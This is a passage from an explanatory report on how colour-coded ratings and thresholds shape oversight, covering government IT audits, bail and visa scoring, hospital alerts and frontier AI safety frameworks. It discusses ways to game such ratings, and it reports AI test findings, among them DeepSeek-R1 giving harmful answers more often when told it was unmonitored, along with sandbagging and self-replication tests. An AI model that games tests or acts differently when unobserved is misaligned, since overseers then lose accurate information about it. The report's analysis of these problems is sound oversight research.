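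The Social Security Administration set new baselines for all its projects at the start of every financial year to match that year's funding. In its 2013 audit, GAO found that management reports showed a schedule variance of 0% for one project, while a review by the agency's CIO described it as more than a year late, with no date for its next milestone.

Small slips can add up to a large one in this way. If a $10 million project overruns its latest budget by 9% each year, and its managers then adopt the higher figure as the new budget, the project is rated green every year. After four years it costs $14.1 million, which is 41% over the original budget and well into red.

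A new baseline can be legitimate when the old plan has become hopeless, because managers can't use that plan to judge how the remaining work is going. GAO allows for this in its guidance but says that such changes should be rare. It did not accuse Social Security of resetting baselines to improve its colours, but the overseer lost the same information whatever the motive. The agency agreed to revise its process.

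Eight of the 80 projects in the audit were red at some point in 2012, and agencies held high-level reviews of seven. The eighth, a human resources system at the Department of Agriculture, was also due for a review, but officials decided to set a new baseline instead, changing the project's cost and schedule commitments to match its actual performance.

Agencies removed other projects from the Dashboard altogether. The Department of Energy reclassified several supercomputers as facilities, which removed $368 million of investments, almost a quarter of its IT spending. One of these supercomputers was Sequoia, then the most powerful computer in the world. The Department of Commerce removed $447 million of satellite ground systems, or 26% of its IT spending. A ground system for polar satellites had been red in every month of 2012.

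Both departments defended their decisions. Energy said the investments included laboratory buildings as well as computers. Commerce said it was now reviewing its satellites more often and in more detail, with monthly assessments by its CIO. If so, this may have been better oversight, but Congress and the public could no longer see the ratings. GAO considered both changes contrary to the legal definition of IT. An OMB official said the office had no power to stop them.

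Reclassification can also make the underlying problem worse. Japan's fuel economy standard is lower for heavier cars and drops at set weights. Ito and Sallee, as summarised by Hyland and colleagues, found that manufacturers had made about 10% of vehicles heavier to reach the next weight class.

### Testing an AI system until it passes

The simplest way to get an AI system over a threshold is to repeat the test until it passes. A system with a 30% chance of passing a test has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries (1 − 0.7⁵). If the report mentions only the last test, it can show a pass without anyone falsifying a result.

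The benefits body's audit of its AI agent, which allows up to four unsafe transcripts in 250 for a green, is just as vulnerable. Suppose that auditors draw four separate samples. The manager could report the best of them, or the auditors could pool all 1,000 transcripts and start amber at 15:

| True rate of unsafe transcripts | Green in one audit | Green in the best of four | Green when pooled |
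|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (at the limit) | 89% | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 2% | 44% | 90% | 10% |
| 3% | 13% | 42% | 0.1% |

The last two columns use the same transcripts. An agent at twice its limit will almost certainly look safe if the manager picks the best sample, but almost certainly won't if the auditors count all the transcripts.

Retesting is reasonable when the team has fixed something since the last test, because the old results then describe a different system. But a team can always find some small change to justify a retest. To judge whether the retest was fair, an overseer needs a record of every test, including the failures, and of what changed between them.

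AI developers run many private tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between answers from two anonymous models. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. A ranking has no pass mark, but choosing the best of 27 scores inflates a result just as choosing the best of four audits does.

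A subtler method is to tune the system to the test. The benefits body tests its assistant with the same 100 questions each time, all of which the assistant should refuse, and 97 correct refusals earn a green. Suppose the assistant correctly refuses only 90% of such questions, both on the list and in general. If the supplier sees the list and corrects the ten failures one by one, the score rises to 100%, but claimants who phrase a question differently may see hardly any improvement. Testing with new questions would reveal this. If the supplier instead fixes the cause of the ten failures, the score rises on both the old and the new questions, and the test has led to a real improvement.

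The body could also narrow its definition of a failure. Eight of the assistant's 500 checked answers contained an unsupported claim, a rate of 1.6%, which is rated amber. Suppose the manager proposes to count only claims that could have changed the decision, and three of the eight could not. The rate drops to 1.0% and the rating turns green. The new definition is arguably better because it concentrates on harm. But the assistant is giving the same answers as before, and readers of a chart that showed the drop without a note would think the answers had improved. Recalculating the earlier months under the new definition would prevent this mistake.

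### Perplexity as a limit on capability

A similar dispute has begun over limits on the most advanced AI models. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

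Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, which are words or parts of words, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A lower figure means better prediction. The measure is cheap to compute, gives a single number, and has generally improved as developers have trained larger models on more text, so its appeal is easy to understand.

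Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks.

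The last point looks the most serious. A developer near the limit would want its model to seem worse at predicting text, so it could stop that part of the training just short of the line. It could then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at writing software or planning, without the gain showing up in its perplexity. The model would be like the Chilean drinks, which had less sugar but were just as sweet. A limit might still slow developers down if reinforcement learning were a much more expensive way to reach the same ability. No such limit exists yet, so there are no results to show which would happen.

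### Canada's questionnaire

Canada already has a score with thresholds for government AI. Federal departments must complete its Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. Their answers produce a score, as a percentage of the maximum, that sets one of four impact levels. Level I runs up to 25%, level II to 50%, level III to 75% and level IV to 100%. Higher levels have stricter requirements. For example, the system may make a decision without direct human involvement at level II, but a person must make the final decision at level III.

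A department at 51% therefore has a strong reason to look for one more point. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves. It is public, so staff can try different answers and see how the level changes, much as Irish assessors can.

The calculation contains a further threshold. A department earns separate points for measures that reduce risk, such as consultation and checks on data quality. If it earns at least 80% of the points available, the tool takes 15% off the system's score. A system that scores 58% before the deduction is at level III if the department has 79% of these points, but with 80% its score falls to 49.3% and it moves to level II, where nobody has to review each decision. This could encourage a department to add a useful safeguard, or to describe an existing one more generously.

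There seems to be no published study of whether Canadian scores bunch below the thresholds. Departments have published too few assessments for the usual method to work well, and there are no scores from before the thresholds for comparison. A better check would be to have an independent team use the departments' own documents to answer the questionnaire again for the systems just below 50%. If most of them then scored at level III, the original answers would need an explanation.

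## How overseers read a colour and act on it

Even an accurate colour is useful only if the overseer reads it correctly and responds sensibly. Psychologists have tested how people read colours, mostly with members of the public. Economists and doctors have measured how staff respond in courts and hospitals, where they see a risk score as a category or an alert.

### What categories do to judgement

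People tend to sort evidence into two piles even when nobody asks them to. *The Binary Bias* (Fisher and Keil, 2018) showed this in experiments with 1,851 participants, who summarised conflicting scientific reports and read common kinds of chart. They judged by the difference between the piles and paid too little attention to the strength of each piece of evidence. They did the same with menu prices and factories' carbon dioxide emissions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*.

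Suppose one AI assistant had error rates of 4%, 4%, 4%, 9% and 9% over five months, and another had 6% every month. Both average 6%. A reader who treats 5% as the dividing line sees three good months and two bad ones for the first assistant, and five bad ones for the second. The second looks much worse, though both made the same number of mistakes if they answered the same number of questions each month.

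A dashboard with a threshold at 5% would sort results this way before the reader saw a number, reinforcing the error. But a reader who would have ignored most of the detail loses less when a colour replaces it.

People also pay too little attention to differences within a category. Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing Stars*, found that shoppers separate good reviews (4 or 5 stars) from bad ones (1 or 2) but don't distinguish enough between a 4 and a 5, or between a 1 and a 2. An overseer could easily treat an amber that is almost green the same as one that is almost red.

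People find it easy to read a single risk from a risk matrix but hard to compare risks. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people in the UK, using hypothetical flood risks. In the first, participants saw the risks either on a matrix or in a short text. Those with a standard matrix correctly answered an average of 6.8 of 8 basic questions, such as how likely risk A was. They got only 7.6 of 18 right when the questions involved comparing risks, such as which risk's likelihood had fallen more. Those who read the text averaged 7.2 on the same comparison questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

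The labels caused much of the trouble. Each step along an axis meant a fivefold increase, but the labels ran from 1 to 5. In the second experiment, participants who saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead scored 10.4 on average, compared with 7.6 for those who saw the ordinary labels. Using the matrix made little difference to scores. With the new labels and a separate key, readers of plain text scored 10.9 and users of the standard matrix 10.3. Few participants had used a risk matrix before, so trained risk managers might do better, but many board members also lack that training.

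Those experiments didn't vary the colours. Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) varied them in *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?* and found preliminary evidence that people value a risk reduction more when it crosses a colour boundary. For example, an oversight body might be able to fix only one of two AI agents, each with 20,000 transcripts a month. One fix cuts the first agent's unsafe rate from 1.1% to 0.9% and moves it from amber to green. The other cuts the second agent's rate from 4% to 3% and leaves it red. The colour change could lead the body to choose the first fix, even though it would prevent 40 unsafe transcripts a month and the second would prevent 200.

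The effect was stronger in people who were good with numbers, or appeared only in them, so a numerate board can still be affected. Proto and colleagues advise designers to consider leaving colour out if the aim is to inform people without bias. They think colour may suit a matrix that tells people when to act.

Colours do help people rank things. Egnell and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, asked about 12,000 people in 12 countries to rank similar foods by how healthy they were, first without a label and then with one of five. Nutri-Score, a single grade with a letter and a colour, improved the rankings most. Traffic lights with a colour for each nutrient came second, and a label that gave the same information in numbers came last. (Some of the researchers had helped to develop Nutri-Score.)

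Ranking foods more accurately only slightly changed what people bought. When Dubois and colleagues (2021) tested four nutrition labels in 60 French supermarkets, the effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. Nutri-Score again did best, raising purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14%, but it didn't change purchases of the rest. The effects of dashboards in laboratory studies may well shrink in the same way once readers are busy and have something to lose from the decision.

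About one man in twelve and one woman in 200 of northern European descent have trouble telling red from green. A board of six men and six women from that population has a 42% chance of including at least one such person. An easy fix is to print the word in the cell or give each status its own shape. The shade can also matter. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025), a study of wildfire maps, found evidence that people take darker shades to mean more risk, so a dark green next to a pale amber is a bad choice.

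The idea that red impairs people's thinking has less support. The review *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion* covers 50 results from experiments that briefly showed people red before a test of ability. Red had no effect in 28 of them, and another 7 were mixed.

### The visa queue

From 2015 until August 2020, the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. The tool used records of past immigration abuse and a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. An officer then decided each case. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) gives the results for visit visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017. Bolt was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration.

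| Colour | Applications | Officers granted | Decisions expected per officer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 25 |

The colour determined how much work an officer put into a case. Based on a working day of seven and a half hours, the targets allowed 6 minutes for a green application, 13 for an amber and 18 for a red. Managers had to review decisions to refuse a green application or grant a red one, but not decisions that agreed with the colour. Officers granted about 13,000 green applications in those two months, more than half of all decisions, without needing a manager's review.

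Bolt warned that the tool could in effect make the decisions through confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act warns of a related problem, automation bias. Staff said they treated the colour only as a guide, but when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the colour to justify those decisions.

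The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, later took the Home Office to court. It argued that the tool discriminated by nationality and that past refusals fed into new ratings, which led to more refusals. The Home Office dropped the tool before the case reached a hearing, without accepting the claims.

The figures in the table don't show whether the colour influenced decisions. If the tool was any good at finding weak applications, officers would have refused more of the reds even without seeing a colour. If they would have granted 55% of the red applications without colours, the colour lowered the grant rate by about 6 percentage points. If they would have granted 80%, it lowered the rate by about 31 points, and the table is equally consistent with both cases.

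Over the same two months, however, Croydon's officers granted 72% of the red applications to settle in the UK and only 63% of the amber ones, so they can't simply have been following the colour in those cases.

Someone temporarily deleted one of the tool's questions by mistake, and some applications that would normally have been green came out amber. Comparing those applicants with similar ones from the week before could have been a better test of how the colour affected them, but Bolt mentions only the extra work that the mistake caused.

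Bolt also recommended that the Home Office deal with the risk of confirmation bias in green cases. The Home Office accepted three of the report's five recommendations in full and two in part. Inspectors later still had to ask for checks that covered all three colours, according to another Home Office response. By the winter of 2022-23 the department was using a "Complexity Application Routing Solution", according to ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*. Judging by the name, it sorts applications by how much work they need. Telling officers how complex a case is seems better than telling them how suspicious to be, though in practice they could come to treat complex cases as suspect.

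### Bail and sentencing on either side of a line

When a tool gives each case a score, researchers can isolate the effect of the label by comparing cases just above and just below a threshold. These cases are nearly alike, so if officials treat them very differently, the label is probably the reason.

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. Under the version that began in March 2011, 0 to 5 points meant low risk of missing court or being arrested again, 6 to 13 meant moderate and 14 to 24 meant high. Within a day of the arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, described the case and gave the risk category but not the points. The judge then set bail within a few minutes.

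Albright (2025) calculated the points for about 131,000 of these cases in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to release a defendant without demanding money if the case fell just below the line between low and moderate risk than if it fell just above. State law recommended the same treatment on both sides, so the difference probably comes from whether the judge heard "low" or "moderate".

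Within the moderate band, judges treated cases with 6 points about as leniently as cases with 13. Albright suggests this is because a judge on a short phone call can't tell a low moderate score from a high one once a defendant has a handful of risk factors.

A category can also come with an instruction, which has a separate effect. In June 2011 Kentucky began recommending release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk cases, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The categories already existed, so Albright could compare the gap between moderate and high cases before and after the change. The recommendation alone made lenient bail 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points more likely for cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Judges had granted it in 16% of those cases.

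The recommendation affected decisions even when it gave the judge no new information. Among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation gets less of the blame if the defendant commits another crime. A board is similarly protected from blame if it lets a green-rated system run, but not if it pauses the system on a hunch. This could make boards too slow to question a green rating.

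Lenient bail in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, so judges still demanded money in roughly half the cases where the state advised against it. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people were locked up, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. The finding on detention is compatible with Albright's results, since some defendants pay their bail and go home anyway.

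Virginia used a score to recommend some people convicted of nonviolent crimes for alternatives to prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that people who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people who just missed, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of those who qualified.

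The size of the effect is uncertain. In their online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimate the gap at 1.75 months on an average sentence of 10.7 months, but the margin of error runs from about five days to more than three months.

The score influenced sentencing even though it predicted reoffending only weakly. It ranked a person who reoffended as riskier than one who didn't 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers' own model, which used more information, reached only 59%. Officials can evidently respond to a label without knowing how accurate it is.

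Judges' departures from the score varied with the defendant's age and race. Judges gave young defendants sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, probably because they considered the young less to blame. They also gave Black defendants sentences about 12% longer than those of others in the same position. An overseer who is free to overrule a colour can therefore bring in prejudice as well as considerations that the score rightly or wrongly left out. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

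### A hospital alert with instructions attached

Stanford Hospital used a commercial model, the Epic Deterioration Index, to give each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, based on 31 measurements. When the score reached 65, the system sent the patient's nurse and doctor an alert with instructions to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes. They then decided for themselves whether to do anything more.

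Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients whose highest scores were within seven points of the alert threshold of 65. At that threshold, the alert reduced emergencies (calls to the rapid response team, moves to intensive care or cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points. They found no such difference at the threshold in data from before the alerts began.

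The margin of error is wide, from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and it included zero when the researchers compared patients more than nine points from the threshold. Deaths hardly changed, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect in either direction. Staff also decide whether to make calls and transfers, so part of the fall could mean that nurses and doctors dealt with a problem on the ward, which may or may not have been better for the patient.

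The index itself isn't especially good. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, which covered 362,926 patient encounters, found that a simple score that staff can calculate without a computer outperformed it. The meeting and the checklist may therefore have produced much of the benefit, though Gallo and colleagues evaluated the whole package and couldn't separate the effects of its parts. This suggests that a mediocre signal on a RAG dashboard may still be worth having if everyone knows what to do when it appears.

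Most of these estimates apply only to cases close to a threshold, and none shows how judges or nurses would have treated a case well inside the red range if they had not seen the label.

### Colours on AI output

Researchers have run a few experiments with colours on the output of AI systems. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to compare products using a language model that was sometimes wrong. Participants relied too much on the wrong answers. When the researchers used colour to highlight information likely to be unreliable, participants caught many more of the errors and made better decisions.

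How much a colour helps depends on what it marks. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2025) gave 30 programmers code written by an AI model. Highlighting the parts the model had generated with the lowest probability was no better than having no highlights. Highlighting the parts that a second model predicted programmers would change helped them finish faster and make more targeted edits.

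In both studies, people checked a single answer or piece of code. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared how people supervise AI agents with and without a red, amber or green status. This is a serious gap because an agent may take hundreds of steps between an overseer's checks of the dashboard.

There is even less evidence on boards. Every experiment and threshold study above looked at one person, or a nurse and a doctor, handling one case at a time. A board sees many colours at once and discusses them. Its members might correct each other's misreadings, or they might all follow the first person who sounds confident. A board can also ask for the evidence and come back next month, which a Kentucky judge on the phone could not. The closest evidence on senior overseers is GAO's 2013 audit, which found that agencies had held high-level reviews of seven of the eight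 projects that had been rated red. This suggests that red ratings get attention, but it isn't evidence that the attention improves the projects.

### When a colour stops prompting action

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System. It used five colours to show the threat of terrorism, from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). The national level started at yellow. It rose to orange five times in 2002 and 2003, each time for about a month at most, but it never fell to blue or green in the system's nine years.

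The threat level for air travel got stuck at a higher colour, orange. In August 2006 British police broke up a plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic. US officials put flights from Britain to the United States on red for a few days and all other commercial flights on orange. Flights were still on orange when the US government abolished the system in April 2011. A traveller who heard in 2010 that the level was orange learned nothing about the risk that day and had no particular action to take.

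Officials had little incentive to lower the colour, because whoever did so would have been blamed for any attack that followed, while nobody would have lost their job for leaving it alone. The manager of an AI system may be similarly reluctant to turn an amber back to green after an incident.

The early alerts did change some people's behaviour. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (2005), studied Washington, D.C. from March 2002 to July 2003. The police put more officers on the streets when the level was orange, and crime fell by about 6.6% on those days. Those alerts were short, and the police had a definite response to them, while the public had only general advice to be vigilant. The system's replacement issued alerts about particular threats, each with an expiry date.

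At the end of March 2026, 58% of the UK government's major projects were rated amber. NISTA says that an amber project looks feasible but has significant issues that need management attention, and that prompt action should prevent an overrun. The rating is therefore meant to prompt action, but because most projects have it, a minister who hears that a project is amber learns only that it is like most of the others. Projects rated red get extra support from NISTA.

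This doesn't prove that people ignore ambers. Eighteen projects went from amber to green during the year, and 21 of the 42 that left the portfolio were amber when they left. The totals don't show how long the others had been amber, whether anyone acted because of the colour, or who chose each rating. NISTA sets the rating if it has recently supported or reviewed the project. Otherwise, the project's own senior official sets it.

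In April 2026 NISTA cut the portfolio to about 80 projects to concentrate its help where it was most needed. It should therefore have fewer amber-rated projects to look at, although departments still have to monitor the projects it removed.

In hospitals, researchers can count how often an alert leads to action. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 35,627 admissions to general wards, of which 2,906 set off an alert. Staff could choose whether to respond, and they reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 48.4% of these cases. Of the patients who got a response, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of those whose alerts were not followed up. Because staff made this choice, the two groups may have differed from the start. Leaving about half of the alerts without a response could even be sensible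 if staff can tell which ones need it.

### What to do about an amber

The right response to an amber depends on how often ambers turn out to reflect real faults and on what each response costs. Suppose the imaginary benefits body's dashboard shows amber for its AI agent. If the fault is real and nobody acts, it will cost claimants £200,000. A quick check costs £5,000 and, if it finds a real fault, leads to a fix in time to prevent 60% of the harm. Pausing the agent at once prevents all of the harm but costs £50,000 in extra staff time.

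If p is the chance that the fault is real, carrying on costs £200,000 × p on average. Checking costs £5,000 + £80,000 × p, because 40% of the harm still happens. Pausing costs £50,000 whether or not the fault is real.

| Chance that the fault is real | Carry on | Check first | Pause at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **£4,000** | £6,600 | £50,000 |
| 20% | £40,000 | **£21,000** | £50,000 |
| 80% | £160,000 | £69,000 | **£50,000** |

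Checking costs less than carrying on when p is above 4.2%, and pausing costs less than checking when p is above 56%, so the body should check when p is between those values. A check would be worth its cost even if 19 out of 20 ambers were false alarms, but pausing the agent at every amber would waste money unless most ambers were real. Similarly, only about 20% of alerts at the Stanford threshold were correct, which is far too low to justify moving every patient to intensive care but may be enough to justify a short meeting at the bedside.

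The share of agents leaving green that are over the limit depends on how common such agents are, as well as on the test. In the audit of 250 transcripts, an agent at the limit leaves green 10.8% of the time, and an agent at twice the limit does so 56.1% of the time. If one agent in ten is at twice the limit and the rest are exactly at the limit, 37% of the agents that leave green are over it. If only one in fifty is at twice the limit, the share drops to about 10%. Under the costs assumed here, checking is the right response in both cases.

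People don't naturally respond this way. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If 20% of ambers are real, an overseer who did this would check one in five, at an average cost of £36,200 per amber. Checking every amber would bring the average down to £21,000, so the overseer would lose four-fifths of the benefit of checking them all.

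But checking every amber rating takes time and money. A body with 25 ambers would spend £125,000 a month on checks. If it can afford to check only eight, it needs the measurements behind the colours to decide which ones.

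## Colour zones and thresholds at frontier AI developers

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, face a larger version of the benefits body's problem when they decide whether a model that might help someone make a biological weapon is safe enough to release. Many have written down in advance which abilities would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve developers have published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

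OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use named levels. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, uses green, yellow and red. It has published the test scores behind its colours, so readers can check how the scores led to the ratings.

### Yellow lines, red lines and six dots

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives results for 18 models from seven companies, with testing up to 10 July 2025. It covers seven areas of risk: cyber offence, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents.

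A red line is an outcome that the developer considers intolerable, such as an AI system causing real-world destruction through cyber attacks. A yellow line is an early warning that a model may be starting to make such an outcome possible. In practice, it is a score on a test. A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone and can be deployed routinely with continuous monitoring. In the yellow zone, a model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is lower.

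None of the 18 models is the laboratory's own, so it is a more independent rater than a developer judging its own product, but its yellow ratings do not oblige anyone to act.

An overview table rates each test on a finer scale of six dots, apparently two for each colour. Autonomous cyber attack has two dots (green) and persuasion has three (yellow). Collusion has no rating because it depends on how many agents interact, not just on what one model can do.

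The table has a row for each test but none for individual models, so a company planning to use one of the 18 models can't look up that model's colour. A low rating for the whole group can also hide an outlier. Uncontrolled AI research has a single dot, the lowest rating given. In one of the tests behind that rating, the laboratory told models either that it was monitoring their answers for safety or that it wasn't, and then tried to trick them into giving harmful answers. The tricks worked on DeepSeek-R1 13% of the time when it was told it was being monitored and 35% when it was told it wasn't. No other model's rate rose by more than 3 percentage points.

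### From 8,913 people to a yellow zone

The link between test and colour is easiest to follow for persuasion. The laboratory recruited 8,913 people, each of whom discussed three statements with a model, such as that countries should vigorously develop nuclear energy. Participants first rated their agreement from 1 to 10. The model, posing as a helpful assistant, then tried over more than five turns of conversation to move them towards the opposite view, and they rated their agreement again.

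An attempt succeeded if the rating moved at all in the intended direction, so a shift from 3 to 4 counted as much as a shift from 3 to 9. The yellow line is a success rate of 60%.

| Model | Success rate with people | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.1% | Yellow |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | Green |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | Green |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | Green |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | Green |
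| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | Green |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is close enough to the line that chance could have determined which side it fell on. If the conversations were spread evenly over the ten models in the study, each model had about 2,700, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points. A model's side can also depend on the measure used. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet had the same average shift in opinion, 2.36 points, so a line based on that measure would have put them on the same side.

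Shanghai AI Lab places most models in the yellow zone for persuasion, but that rating is mostly evidence of how well they persuade another AI model. It depends on experiments in which the models tried to change o4-mini's rating or vote. Eight of ten models passed 60% on the rating task, and 20 of 23 model versions did so on the voting task. In tests with people, only one of the nine models with published results crossed the yellow threshold. The laboratory also found that AI "voters" gave in more easily than people, 76% of the time compared with 51%, and warned against using them as stand-ins for humans.

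The laboratory proposed the 60% line after seeing the results, and describes it only as a practical early warning. The line equals a "safety score" of 0.4, which is one minus the success rate. The laboratory also uses 0.4 for dishonesty, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and self-replication. Four such different dangers are unlikely to begin at the same score, so 0.4 is probably a convention. Nothing suggests that the laboratory picked its lines to get particular colours, but a rater who sets thresholds after the tests could do that.

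### What became of "cannot rule out"

For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory says in its abstract that it is "unable to rule out" that most models are in the yellow zone. On two of the three tests, the results are not close to the threshold, although the abstract's wording suggests doubt about them.

The test of hazardous biological knowledge combines four results: the model's error rate on questions about dangerous biology, its error rate at recognising toxic proteins, and how often it refuses two kinds of dangerous request. Higher is safer on all four, and the safety score is their average. To set the yellow line, the laboratory took an expert score of 60.5% on the biology questions, assumed 80% for the proteins, and required 80% for each kind of refusal:

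(39.5 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 4 = 54.9

It rounds this to 55%. (The expert score comes from just two people.) Applying the same method to the published results for each model gives these counts:

| Test | Yellow line | Models past the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faulty biology experiments | below 41.3% | 0 of 18 |
| Hazardous biological knowledge | below 55% | 16 of 18 |
| Hazardous chemical knowledge | below 51.3% | 17 of 18 |

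There is little doubt that most models crossed the lines for hazardous knowledge, but it is unclear whether crossing them makes anyone more dangerous. The laboratory notes that earlier studies found some models gave people no significant advantage over using the internet, even though models did well on one of these tests. But its testers made little effort to draw out the models' full abilities, so a determined attacker might get more from them. The laboratory asks for detailed threat modelling, a study of who could do what with the model's help, before anyone draws firmer conclusions.

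The safety score has a weakness because it averages a model's knowledge with how often it refuses dangerous requests. A model that answered every knowledge question correctly but refused every dangerous request would score 50, as would one that got every question wrong and refused nothing. Both would be rated yellow, although neither would give much help to someone making a weapon.

Averaging also affects the result of the test on faulty experiments, which has two parts. On the part that involves finding errors in laboratory instructions, o4-mini (45.1%) and Claude 4 Sonnet (44.6%) scored higher than the human experts (38.4%). Both models scored well below the experts on the other part, so their averages stayed on the green side.

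The overview table leaves out almost all of this uncertainty. Hazardous biological knowledge has three dots (yellow), the same as persuasion, which the abstract puts in the yellow zone without reservation. Fixing faulty experiments has two dots (green), although the laboratory warns in the text that well-prompted models may already be beyond that zone. In the chapter on cyber offence, the laboratory again says that it can't rule out a crossing, but this time the table shows green and the abstract says that no model crossed.

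The colour for self-replication depends on how the laboratory combines the results for different models. The laboratory gave AI agents an overloaded computer service to manage, to see whether they would copy themselves to cope. Qwen 2.5 72B made more than three copies in every trial, while the Claude models never did. The abstract says that most models are green for this risk, but the chapter concludes that AI agents "currently occupy a yellow zone", apparently because it goes by the worst colour rather than the most common one.

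The abstract's most reassuring claim, that no model crossed a red line, has the least evidence behind it. For cyber offence, persuasion, deception and self-replication, the laboratory says its tests cannot properly assess the red line. It recommends more realistic simulations and, for most of these areas, expert judgement. An overseer who saw only the colours would reasonably assume that someone had checked for red and not found it.

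### New scores without new colours

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its overview table describes each area of risk but has no column for zones, and the chapters on cyber offence, persuasion and deception don't place any model in a zone. The report gives four reasons for the update, including more capable models and the spread of AI agents, but none explains why the zone ratings are missing.

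Readers can still apply the old thresholds to the new results. In the new experiments on persuading another AI model, all ten models had success rates above 60%, ranging from 82% to 99% for changing the other model's rating and from 65% to 94% for changing its vote. All ten would be yellow under the July 2025 rule.

Cyber offence is harder to rate in this way. The July 2025 threshold for autonomous attacks was a safety score of 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best attacker in version 1.5, has an attack score of 0.335. If the safety score is one minus that figure, the model would be on the green side, though the test has since grown. The results also conflict on an important warning sign, getting past an up-to-date firewall. According to the text, no model did so, but the table of scores shows three models succeeding one time in three.

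The new version is more useful to engineers because Liu and colleagues tested fixes as well as dangers and showed where each fix works. Reminding agents to treat downloaded code as unsafe cut the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro used malicious code from 95% to 3%, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS stayed at 89%. A single colour for the area would hide this difference. But officials now have to work out from the tables whether a model needs controlled deployment.

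### A wider margin for models that anyone can download

The laboratory's rules still use the colours, although many of the latest results do not. Framework 2.0, which the laboratory wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, sets yellow and red lines for risks including cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. In 2026, Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published a companion, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It keeps those lines but argues that an open-weight model should count as crossing them at a lower level of ability.

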